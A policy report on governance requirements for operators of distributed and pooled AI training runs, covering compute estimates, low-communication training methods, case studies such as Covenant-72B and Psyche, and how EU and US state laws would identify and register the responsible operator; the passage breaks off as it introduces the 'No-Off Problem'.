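# Governance requirements for operators of large distributed training runs

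## How one training run is spread over many sites, and who takes part

A distributed training run trains one AI model on computers at several sites. In a single-owner run, one company controls all the sites, whether it owns or rents them. In a pooled run, many independent owners lend or sell computing power. Google and OpenAI have both trained leading models across more than one data centre. Start-ups and cryptocurrency projects have trained smaller models on machines that belong to dozens or hundreds of people and are connected only over the internet. Proposals to oversee powerful AI often assume a large data centre that officials can find and inspect. Pooled runs fit that assumption poorly, which raises the question of what to require of the people in charge of a run, wherever its computers are.

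### Training, weights and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets the weights. At each step, the computers pass a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and work backwards through the model to find how a small change in each weight would reduce that error. The list of these corrections is called the gradient. The computers then adjust every weight slightly and repeat the process with a new batch, often hundreds of thousands of times. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model, copy it or train it further.

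The unit for all this arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a computer.) The usual estimate of a run's total is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The six has a simple origin. On the forward pass each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, another 4.

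In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, the same figure as in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for any one token, and for these N counts the active weights. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active. For 18 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using the total parameter count by mistake would give 23 times as much.

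### Training apart and synchronising rarely

The usual way to divide a run among sites is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch. The sites then exchange gradients so that every copy makes the same adjustment before the next batch begins. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculated that with a 671-billion-parameter model and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange would take about eight days. The run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so training would take about 5,000 years.

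Low-communication training gets round this by letting the copies drift apart for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All sites start from the same weights. Each then trains alone for H steps on its own data and subtracts its new weights from the starting ones, which leaves a record of everything it changed. The sites average these differences and apply the average to the shared starting point, and everyone begins again from the result. For M sites, with θ for the weights,

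Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_start − θ_m), and θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ).

If the outer optimiser, OuterOpt, only subtracted Δ, the new model would be the plain average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues found that adding momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into each new one, gave much better models.

The copies now exchange data only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. The DiLoCo researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. But the loss grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 copies would need six times the FLOP of a centralised run to get the same result.

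Compression cuts the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that Covenant AI trained on computers whose owners could join without anyone's approval. Each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries in its update, rounded to 2 bits each, and kept the remainder to add to later updates. This made each message more than 146 times smaller. Participants computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for about 70 seconds, at speeds that a good household fibre line can reach. INTELLECT-1, whose model was a seventh of the size, had needed about 8.3 minutes of communication after every 38 minutes of computing.

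All these methods require each participant to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research, another start-up, splits the model into pieces. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each machine holds one of seven consecutive groups of layers, compresses its results about a hundredfold, and passes them to a machine with the next group. A gaming graphics card can then contribute to a model far too large for its memory. An ordinary contributor also never has the complete weights, which is relevant to who controls the finished model.

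### Who fills which role

Four roles recur in this report. The operator decides what to train, starts and stops the run, and controls the resulting model. A compute provider, either a cloud company or a network that recruits others, supplies the computers. A contributor is an individual or firm that lends or sells computing power to a pooled run. A certifier is an outside body that checks the operator and grants, suspends or withdraws a certificate.

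A company with several data centres of its own is both operator and compute provider, and needs no contributors. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. The main motive for spreading out a run is electricity, since few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer. Epoch AI sketched a run over 23 sites beside existing gas plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Reliability is another motive. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. The system did useful work 40% of the time when it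 ran as a single block that could shrink around failures, and 86% of the time when it was split into 16 groups that did not wait for one another. A company that rents its sites is still the operator, but its landlord is a separate compute provider.

When a start-up coordinates a run, the roles are split among several parties. Prime Intellect chose who could take part in INTELLECT-1, which had at most 14 groups of machines at a time, with 112 chips in all. Pluralis opened its 2026 run, Pluralis-8B, to anyone, and 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, took part over 40 days, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster. Clearly no single entity owns it, but the claim about orchestration is doubtful, because a single component called the Authorizer admits every machine, verifies its software, assigns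 it a part of the model and sets the pace at which newcomers enter. Pluralis also hosts the services that monitor the run and save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights as training proceeds. These facts make Pluralis the operator. Unless it stores the saved pieces separately, the checkpoint service is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no one ever possesses the full weights.

A consortium would be a group of institutions, such as universities and public computing centres, that supply machines and decide jointly how to use them. Clear large-scale examples are hard to find. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes perhaps the nearest one, the training of a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union. There the public supplies the machines and a separate team uses them.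 Marin has a similar division, since *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) reports that the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing power. In a true consortium, the operator would be a joint body, which would need some legal form before anyone could register it or hold it to any requirements.

Covenant-72B belongs to the fourth arrangement, a network that software coordinates. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that many computers maintain) whose sections, called subnets, pay participants in tokens for computing work. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* explains that to join, a participant created an online storage folder and posted its location and a reading key on the blockchain. A program called Gauntlet tested whether each submitted update reduced the model's error on small samples of text. It marked down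 participants whose updates helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them, a sign of copying. The best-scoring updates went into the model.

People at Covenant AI still made the most important decisions. They chose the design and the data, extended the training schedule when fewer participants took part than planned, and reduced the size of the outer updates when progress stalled late in the run. Covenant AI then trained a chat version outside the network and published the weights. By its own report, then, Covenant AI was the operator, and Gauntlet was a tool for managing contributors. Gauntlet graded the contributors' work but never Covenant AI's, so it was not a certifier either.

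The next model from the same subnet is a harder case. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a page that accompanies the released model, describes a 70-day contest in mid-2026 with no prescribed data, hardware or training method. Independent participants trained the current best version however they liked and submitted the result as a challenger, which replaced the champion only if it was better by a statistically secure margin. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels. Nobody directed the training, but those who set the rules influenced the result indirectly, since they chose the margin and the architecture, and the mixture of texts used for scoring changed as the models improved. A regulator would have to decide whether the definition of an operator includes them.

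### "Distributed" and "decentralised"

The literature has no agreed terms for these arrangements. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose reserving "distributed" for training across distant pools of compute under a central entity, and "decentralised" for training on compute from a community with no central coordinator. They are right that policy writing confuses the two, and that a technology company with five data centres raises different problems from a crowd of volunteers.

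This report, however, uses "distributed" for both. The proposed terms combine who owns the computers with whether anyone is in charge, and these can vary separately. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1 as an example of decentralised training, yet a company chose its participants. They also note that no training protocol was fully decentralised as of mid-2025. "Single-owner" and "pooled" describe only who owns the computers, not who, if anyone, is in charge of the run.

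### How large pooled runs have become

At the end of December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in pooled runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. If both rates held, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B, ran at an estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

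The table compares the runs with published sizes. Compute is calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Marin, which was not a pooled run and is included for comparison, N is the number of active parameters.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 nodes at once, by approval |
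| Consilience 40B (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | by approval |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 per round, open |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes, open |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 2026 | 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | not pooled |

Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, within the range Epoch AI had given for 2025. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. This is a real achievement for training over ordinary internet connections, but a model that scored only slightly higher than one from 2023 was still well behind the frontier.

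Accounts of the run disagree about how many peers took part. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, counts about 20 peers with roughly 160 chips, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives more than 70. The counts differ because peers came and went. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates at any step and that Gauntlet accepted at most 20 per round, and 16.9 on average, but that at least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. They call 70 a lower bound because they counted registered identities, and an identity can pass from one owner to another. One owner could also hold several identities, which would make the count too high, so the blockchain alone cannot establish how many people or firms trained the model.

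Figures in the same report suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of the network's speed may be too high. In each round of just over 21 minutes, 16.9 peers each took 30 steps, processing 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. The run therefore handled about 157,000 tokens a second, which is roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by the 6ND rule and less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI may have counted capacity that this run never used. If the lower figure is more accurate, a frontier data centre was several thousand times faster than the network, rather than 300 times.

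Some reports cite models with more than 72 billion parameters. 0G, a company that sells decentralised computing, points to DiLoCoX, a training framework from June 2025 demonstrated at 107 billion parameters. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-connected nodes. Both figures show how large a model a method can handle, but a short test of a huge model may take little compute. BlockEden.xyz described plans for a trillion-parameter run on the Bittensor subnet after Covenant AI left the network in a dispute. There is no sign that it was completed, and Teutonic-I, which did come out of that subnet, has 8.6 billion parameters. As of early December 2026, Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest completed pooled run by training compute, although growth of 20 times a year would have produced a much larger one by now.

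Estimates of how far pooling could grow usually start from Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it drew on about 280,000 graphics processors and reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of GPT-4's training run. Kryś and colleagues warn against a direct conversion, because training a model is a very different workload from simulating proteins. Folding@home is better evidence of how many machines people will lend than of what those machines could train. Epoch AI also considered the Bitcoin network, with some $30 billion of equipment, and concluded that pooled networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but would probably not reach the frontier this decade.

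### Why regulate the operator

A regulator could place duties on any of the parties to a run. Contributors are a poor choice because there may be hundreds of them, they leave without notice, and replacements take over their work. Compute providers are better placed, but each sees only its own part of the run. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that no single piece attracts attention or crosses a legal threshold. Low-communication training makes this easier, since sites that exchange data once every 38 minutes leave little pattern in the traffic for a provider to notice.

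The operator, by contrast, knows the whole run. It chose the data, can add up the compute, and in most arrangements can halt training or withhold the weights. A duty on the operator also applies in the same way whether the run is in one building or spread over a thousand homes. Such a duty is hard to apply to a run that has no operator or that nobody can stop, but Kryś and colleagues regard such runs as a future possibility, not something that exists today. They also suggest that government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences keep up. Pooled runs are still small, so one objection is that regulating them now would be disproportionate. For now, duties that begin at very large amounts of compute would fall almost entirely on companies that own or rent data centres.

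This report considers three requirements for operators. Public identification would list the operator, and the people who ultimately own or control it, on an official public register. Institutional independence would bar a compute provider from controlling the operator through ownership, finance, contracts, staff or technology. Democratic accountability would oblige the operator to explain its decisions to a public or its representatives, who could impose consequences. A law could impose any one of these without the others. Kryś and colleagues and Epoch AI both discuss regulating large distributed training runs, but neither mentions a law that combines all three requirements. This is weak evidence that no such law exists, since both wrote in 2025 and neither set out to survey legislation. Whether one exists now is unconfirmed.

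## Naming the operator: who must be on the public register, and what it must show

A duty on the operator works only if officials can find out who the operator is. For a single-owner run this is usually easy, because one company chooses the data, controls the machines and puts its name on the model. But a pooled run may involve a start-up that wrote the software, a network that recruited the machines, and contributors who appear only as accounts on a blockchain. A registrar (the office that keeps the register) would have to decide which of them is the operator, establish its legal identity and owners, register it, link the entry to a particular run, and keep the entry correct while the run continues.

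### A practical test of control

The registrar can begin with five questions about a run:

1. Who sets the training data and the code?
2. Who admits contributors?
3. Who can halt the run?
4. Who holds the complete weights?
5. Who decides whether, and on what terms, to release the model?

The answers should come from technical and financial records, not from a project's description of itself. Permissions on the code repository show who can change the training program. Billing and account records show who pays to store the training text and who owns the account that uploads the finished model. Where software admits contributors automatically, the question is who can change its rules. In the Pluralis run, this points to the company and its Authorizer.

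Some of these answers are better evidence of who the operator is than others. Many parties can halt a run without directing it, including an electricity supplier or a company that stores the files. The power to halt a run therefore suggests that a party is the operator only if it can also restart the run or change its course. Holding the weights is weak evidence in data-parallel training, where every participant needs a full copy. Decisions about data, code and release are the best evidence, because they determine what the model will be and who will get it.

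A reasonable rule would therefore treat as the operator whoever controls the data and code and decides on release. If two parties divide these powers, both are joint operators, and one of them must agree to answer the registrar's questions. Those who only supply machines, money or storage stay outside the definition unless they can overrule the operator. The foundation that donated computing power to Marin would not become an operator through the gift alone. An operator that cannot halt its own run should still register, and the entry should state that it cannot. (Runs in which the test finds nobody at all need rules of their own.)

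### How existing laws choose the responsible party

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines explaining how it interprets the term. A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. If company A orders a model from company B and releases it, A is the provider. A is still the provider if it uploads the model to a repository that company C runs.

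The guidelines also cover joint projects. When different people or organisations develop a model for a consortium that then places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The European Commission decides case by case. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, adds that the answer depends on the facts and the contracts. This rule suits pooled runs fairly well, since most of them have a coordinator that owns few of the machines. It includes no test for identifying the coordinator, but the five questions could serve as one. The guidelines already use one of them in a similar case. The Commission notes that control of the weights may be an important factor when it is unclear whether the original provider or a later company has modified a model.

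The provider is harder to identify in a contest such as Teutonic-I. The organiser arguably "had" the model developed, which would make it the provider if it also released the result. The contestants whose versions won are harder to classify as providers. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Each winner could stay below a third even if the winners together used several times the original amount.

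California and New York base coverage on the act of training. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or initiated the training of, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, uses the same phrase. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the official text, adds that the developer must have used, or intend to use, computing power above the threshold. The word "initiated" helps with pooled runs because it can cover a coordinator that owns no computers. An ordinary contributor literally trains the model but uses only a small fraction of the total computing power, and so should not be covered.

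New York's definition of a "person" includes partnerships, committees, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert", so a prosecutor could argue that a coordinator and its contributors are together the developer. That reading would bring projects without a legal form under the law, but it could also expose hundreds of people who only lent a graphics card to liability. A register should therefore name the coordinator and expressly exclude contributors who have no say in the run. The definition also mentions only private bodies, whereas the EU's includes public authorities, so the New York law may not cover a run by a government agency.

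In the EU, most duties begin only when the provider places the model on the market, although the provider of a very large model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. The American wording can apply from the first day of training, when a register is most useful because a regulator can still ask for changes to the run. Under the EU's test of name and trademark, a company could also avoid being named as the operator by letting a subsidiary publish the model.

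### Covenant-72B under the test

Covenant-72B makes a good trial case because anyone with the right machines could join.

Lidin and colleagues were clearly responsible for the data and code. They designed the training method and chose about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text for the main phase and a richer mixture of instructions, code, mathematics and other text for the last 14.2 billion tokens. They converted the text into tokens in advance, stored it online and had participants download their assigned portions.

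It is harder to say who controlled admission. The project vetted nobody, but it expected each participant to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which are made for data centres. Gauntlet, the scoring program, then selected whose updates entered the model. Participants could therefore join without approval, but joining gave them no right to influence the result. For the purposes of the test, the people who set Gauntlet's rules controlled admission.

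Who had the power to halt the run is the least certain point. Covenant AI could probably have ended it by withdrawing the training data, and whoever ran Gauntlet could have stalled it by accepting no updates. Participants with full copies of the weights might have tried to continue on their own. Every update also passed through storage owned by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which could have interrupted the run but made no decisions about it. A registrar would need to ask who ran Gauntlet, who held the passwords to the data, and whether a stop order would have reached the participants.

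Every participant held the current model at the end of each round, so possession of the weights does not identify the operator. The release, however, again clearly points to Covenant AI, which published the intermediate and final weights under the Apache licence, allowing others to use and change them freely. Any participant could have leaked an unfinished version, but that is a security problem and not a sign of shared control.

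The test therefore confirms Covenant AI as the operator, but the registrar still needs to identify a legal person. "Covenant AI" is the affiliation most of the paper's authors give, and the contact address uses another name, tplr.ai. Two of the nine authors belong to Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Co-authorship does not make Mila a joint operator, but the registrar should ask whether Mila had any say over the run.

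Existing law would treat this run very differently depending on the jurisdiction. At 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the model is large enough to count as general-purpose in the EU, and Covenant AI is probably its provider. The model would need about 200 times more training compute to fall under the laws of California and New York.

### Checking the operator's identity and owners

For a company, the registrar can begin with an extract from the company register in the operator's home country, which shows that the company exists and who may sign for it. Universities and charities have other founding documents. A group of volunteers may have none, in which case it would have to create a legal body, find an institution willing to act for it, or name individuals who accept responsibility.

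The register must also name the operator's beneficial owners, the people at the end of any chain of companies. A registrar can calculate a person's financial share in the operator by multiplying the percentages along each chain that connects them, then adding the results for all chains. If a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the operator, her financial share is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. But her majority lets her decide how the holding company votes, so she controls 40% of the votes in the operator. The registrar should calculate both figures and use the larger, because otherwise an owner could look less powerful by adding a company to the chain.

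New York's RAISE Act will soon require something close to this. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, a large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model wholly or partly in the state. The statement must give its legal identity, trading names and offices. A privately held company must also list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years, so an owner can't avoid disclosure by selling just before the filing. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has opened registration, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect.

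The requirement has several gaps. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of at least 50%, and many such companies have no shareholder that large. A founder with a tenth of the shares but most of the votes would not appear. The list may also name "persons or entities", so a listed owner could be a holding company instead of a human being. Ownership percentages mean little for a non-profit operator, and it would be more useful to know who can appoint and dismiss its board.

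More importantly for pooled runs, the duty applies only to large developers, those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier version of the act defined "large" by compute, but the March 2026 amendment switched to revenue, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A start-up below the revenue threshold could therefore train a frontier model by coordinating a huge run on other people's machines, without naming its owners. *California SB 53* (2025), which uses a similar revenue threshold, acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

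Section 1428 does not specify how to verify the owners, but it lets the state office decide what information the statement must contain, so the office could demand share registers and identity documents. The fine for a false or missing statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file, although other penalties may apply.

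### What the public can see today

The public can see far more about the models than about the people behind them. In the EU, a provider must publish a summary of its training content, but most other information stays with officials. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, can request technical documentation, including the computing resources used, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. Providers of the largest models send their notifications through a confidential online system, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Act also tells the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones. None of these rules requires a provider to publish its owners' names.

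California's law concentrates on safety plans and does not require an ownership filing. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers above the revenue threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release, while those that meet only the compute threshold must publish a less detailed report.

In New York, large developers must likewise publish a safety framework on their websites, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. The New York State Senate text lets them black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It is unclear whether anyone outside government will see the ownership lists. Section 1428 requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The office could comply by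 publishing only the developers' names, though one could argue that legislators would not have excluded contact details unless the rest of the statement was to be public. A future register should specify in its text whether ownership lists are public.

### What an entry should contain

A useful register needs a record for each operator and a separate one for each training run, since an operator may have several runs under way. The table lists the proposed contents. The public part should let an outsider find out which organization is responsible for a model and who controls that organization. The confidential part should let a regulator check this information and reach someone in an emergency.

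| Subject | Public | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Legal name, trading names, country, registration number | Founding documents, proof that the signatory may act |
| Owners | Names of people who control the operator or own a quarter or more, and the nature of their control | All owners of 5% or more, the chain of companies, dates of birth, home addresses |
| Contact | An official address for enquiries | Names and direct numbers of the people who can halt the run |
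| Control | The party named under each of the five questions | Contracts, account permissions, evidence for each answer |
| Run | Run number, start date, current status, broad range of training compute | Detailed compute estimate, schedule, planned later stages |
| Computers | Single-owner or pooled, countries, main compute providers | Site addresses, each large provider's share |
| Contributors | Approximate number | Identity of any that supply a large share |
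| Model | Release date, licence, digital fingerprint of released weights | Location of unreleased weights, people with access |
| History | Former operators, transfers, corrections | Reasons for changes, open investigations |

The owner thresholds are a compromise. New York's 5% threshold is sensible for a regulator looking for hidden influence, but it also includes investors who have no control over training. The public has a weaker claim to know these investors' names than the names of the people in charge. Site addresses and the location of unreleased weights should stay confidential because publishing them would help thieves.

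To link the entry to a run, the registrar would issue a number before training starts, and the operator would put it in the settings file that every participating machine loads. Contributors could then look up who is in charge before they lend their machines. The Covenant-72B participants used a blockchain to post the locations of their updates, so the operator could have posted a run number there too.

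The operator would also file a fingerprint of the training code at the start and another of the weights on release. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the register. A match shows that the file is the one the operator registered, but not that the operator trained it in the declared way. Fine-tuning the model changes its fingerprint, and the new version needs its own entry if it falls within the rules.

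One entry should cover every training stage that the same operator runs for a model. Covenant AI's chat version, for example, was trained on another 14.8 billion tokens, which took 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, about 1.3% of the compute of the original run. An entry that ended with the pooled stage would have left out the version most people would want to use.

New York requires a new statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Two years is too long for pooled runs, since Pluralis-8B and the Teutonic-I contest both ended within 70 days. The run record should therefore be updated whenever there is a new operator, a halt, a transfer of weights or a release, and the operator should report each of these events within a few days. After Covenant AI left its subnet, for example, an entry listing only the subnet's name would have identified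 the wrong people.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

Owners and engineers publicly named beside a controversial training run may receive threats. Leaving out home addresses and personal telephone numbers reduces the danger somewhat, and New York already withholds contact details. The registrar could also withhold the name of anyone who shows that they face a serious risk of violence, while keeping it on the confidential record. Engineers need not be listed unless they control the operator.

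European law also limits what a public register can show. In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners, because it interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data. A European register of operators might therefore have to reserve owners' names for people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and researchers. This would make it harder for the public to identify who owns an operator, but the operator's own name could remain public.

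The case for privacy is much stronger for contributors. They don't choose the data or decide on the release, and many of those in the Pluralis run used consumer graphics cards, probably at home. A public list of their names, internet addresses or payment accounts would expose them without revealing who was in charge. The regulator does have a reason to know about very large contributors, because they could put pressure on the operator.

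The threshold for identifying contributors should be based on each contributor's share of the run's total compute, counting all accounts with the same owner together. In Covenant-72B, an average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, so each supplied about 6% of the accepted updates. A 5% threshold applied round by round would have caught nearly everyone. Over the whole run, with at least 70 participants, the average share was at most 1.4%. Operators of open networks may see only account numbers. They could ask contributors who approach the threshold to identify themselves to the regulator as a condition of further payment, although a dishonest contributor could divide its machines among accounts that appear unrelated.

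Open-source groups also worry that paperwork could drive volunteers away from large projects. According to the European Commission, EU law already exempts providers of free and open models below the systemic-risk level from preparing technical documentation for officials and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Operators already have most of the information in the proposed entry, and a compute threshold would exempt small projects.

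Liability may be the greater burden. The EU's consortium rule usually makes the coordinator the provider, so a volunteer who agrees to coordinate also takes on legal duties that the other members avoid. A university or foundation could register as the operator on the group's behalf, but only if it had the power to halt the run and withhold the weights. Otherwise the register would name a respectable organization that did not control the run.

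Shell companies, which exist mainly to hide their owners, are a problem for any such list. Someone could hold 24% of an operator through six companies with 4% each, and none would reach New York's 5% line. The state defines a person to include a group "acting in concert", which may allow officials to add the six stakes together, but they would first have to discover the connection. Bank records and the control test can help. If the registered company cannot change the code or release the weights without somebody else's permission, it is probably a front. The registrar should refuse an entry when the chain of ownership ends in a company whose owners nobody will identify. The registrar will still sometimes miss a paid stand-in who tells a consistent story, and the register will then name the wrong person.

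Operators abroad may have little reason to register. The EU rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative there. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution, the company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the provider instead. Officials can then hold that company responsible, but it may know very little about the training. Under the open-source exemption, a foreign group that gives away a model the size of Covenant-72B may not need an EU representative, leaving the regulator without a local contact for the kind of run whose operator is hardest to find. A register should require operators to identify themselves even if they are exempt from appointing a representative.

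New York's rule applies to any large developer that develops a frontier model even partly in the state, and a single contributor's computer there might be enough. It is less clear whether officials could enforce the rule against a foreign start-up with no offices or customers in New York. They would have to rely on others, for instance by using the checks that cloud companies make on their customers or by asking websites to require a run number before hosting a very large model.

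Regulators in different jurisdictions would also need to share the confidential part of the register, since a pooled run can cross many borders. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that American states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. They could share ownership records the same way. An exchange with the EU or with countries in Asia would need agreements on who may see the records, and a government that wanted to protect its developers could decline to join.

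## Runs coordinated by software that no one party can stop

The control test assumes that somebody decides what a run does. Some projects aim to replace that person with a protocol, a set of rules that software applies automatically to admit contributors, assign their work and merge the results. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes two problems that such systems could create. An accountability gap exists when officials can find nobody responsible for a system. An incapacitation gap exists when the person they find has no power to change or stop it. A public register helps only with the accountability gap, and only if there is someone responsible to list.

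### What Psyche automates

Psyche, a training network from the start-up Nous Research, uses a smart contract on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator, to manage its runs. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, and the computers that maintain the blockchain all execute it in the same way.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator that waits until a minimum number of machines has connected. The machines then download the current model, and the coordinator publishes a random number that determines which text each machine trains on and which machines act as witnesses. The machines exchange compressed updates directly with one another, and the witnesses send the coordinator a short proof of whose results they received. If a machine stops responding, the others report it. After enough reports, the coordinator drops it, and the run trains again on the text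 assigned to that machine.

Psyche trains models in epochs of, for example, 500 steps, so that machines can join or leave between epochs. If too few participants remain or too few witnesses confirm the work, the run also enters a "cooldown", during which some machines save the model. Contributors can therefore stop a run if enough of them leave. The coordinator then waits until enough machines have connected, and training resumes.

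### Who can create, change or pause a run

The coordinator enforces settings that somebody chose. For Consilience, Psyche's first large model, Nous Research picked the architecture and datasets and planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. The first run covered about 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the plan. Nous's *The Next Phase of Psyche* then announced several new models, a series of experiments on data mixtures, and a version of its Hermes model built on a ByteDance base model.

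People at Nous decided which models to train, although the same announcement says that the runs take place with "no human intermediary". That phrase may fairly describe how machines receive their work. The new priorities came from the company rather than the contract, whether or not Nous stopped Consilience. The announcement does not say outright that it did, and Lidin and colleagues still called the run ongoing in March 2026.

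Nous Research also controlled which compute providers could join. According to *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company would screen them centrally on the test network and open it to everyone over time.

It is harder to establish who can pause or alter a run, because none of these documents identifies who holds the relevant keys. On Solana, whoever deploys a program can normally replace its code later, unless they give up the key that allows it. A registrar should therefore ask which accounts can replace the coordinator's code, edit a run's settings and change the list of approved machines. If Nous holds all these powers, the smart contract is one of its tools, much as Gauntlet was for Covenant AI. If Nous has given up only the key to the code, it can still direct a run through the settings but can't repair a fault in the coordinator. Based on what it has done so far, Nous is the operator.

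Automated markets for training work divide the roles similarly. *A Lifecycle Cost Analysis of Smart-Contract-Coordinated Federated Learning Marketplaces* (2026) describes contracts that register participants, match trainers to jobs and hold the payment. But a requester still has to make the offer, sign the contract and deposit the money before training begins. That requester is the operator, even though no company acts as an intermediary between it and the trainers.

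### The No-Off Problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) considers what would happen if nobody were in charge of a training run. Long works at Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, so the paper's warning comes from an advocate of decentralised training.

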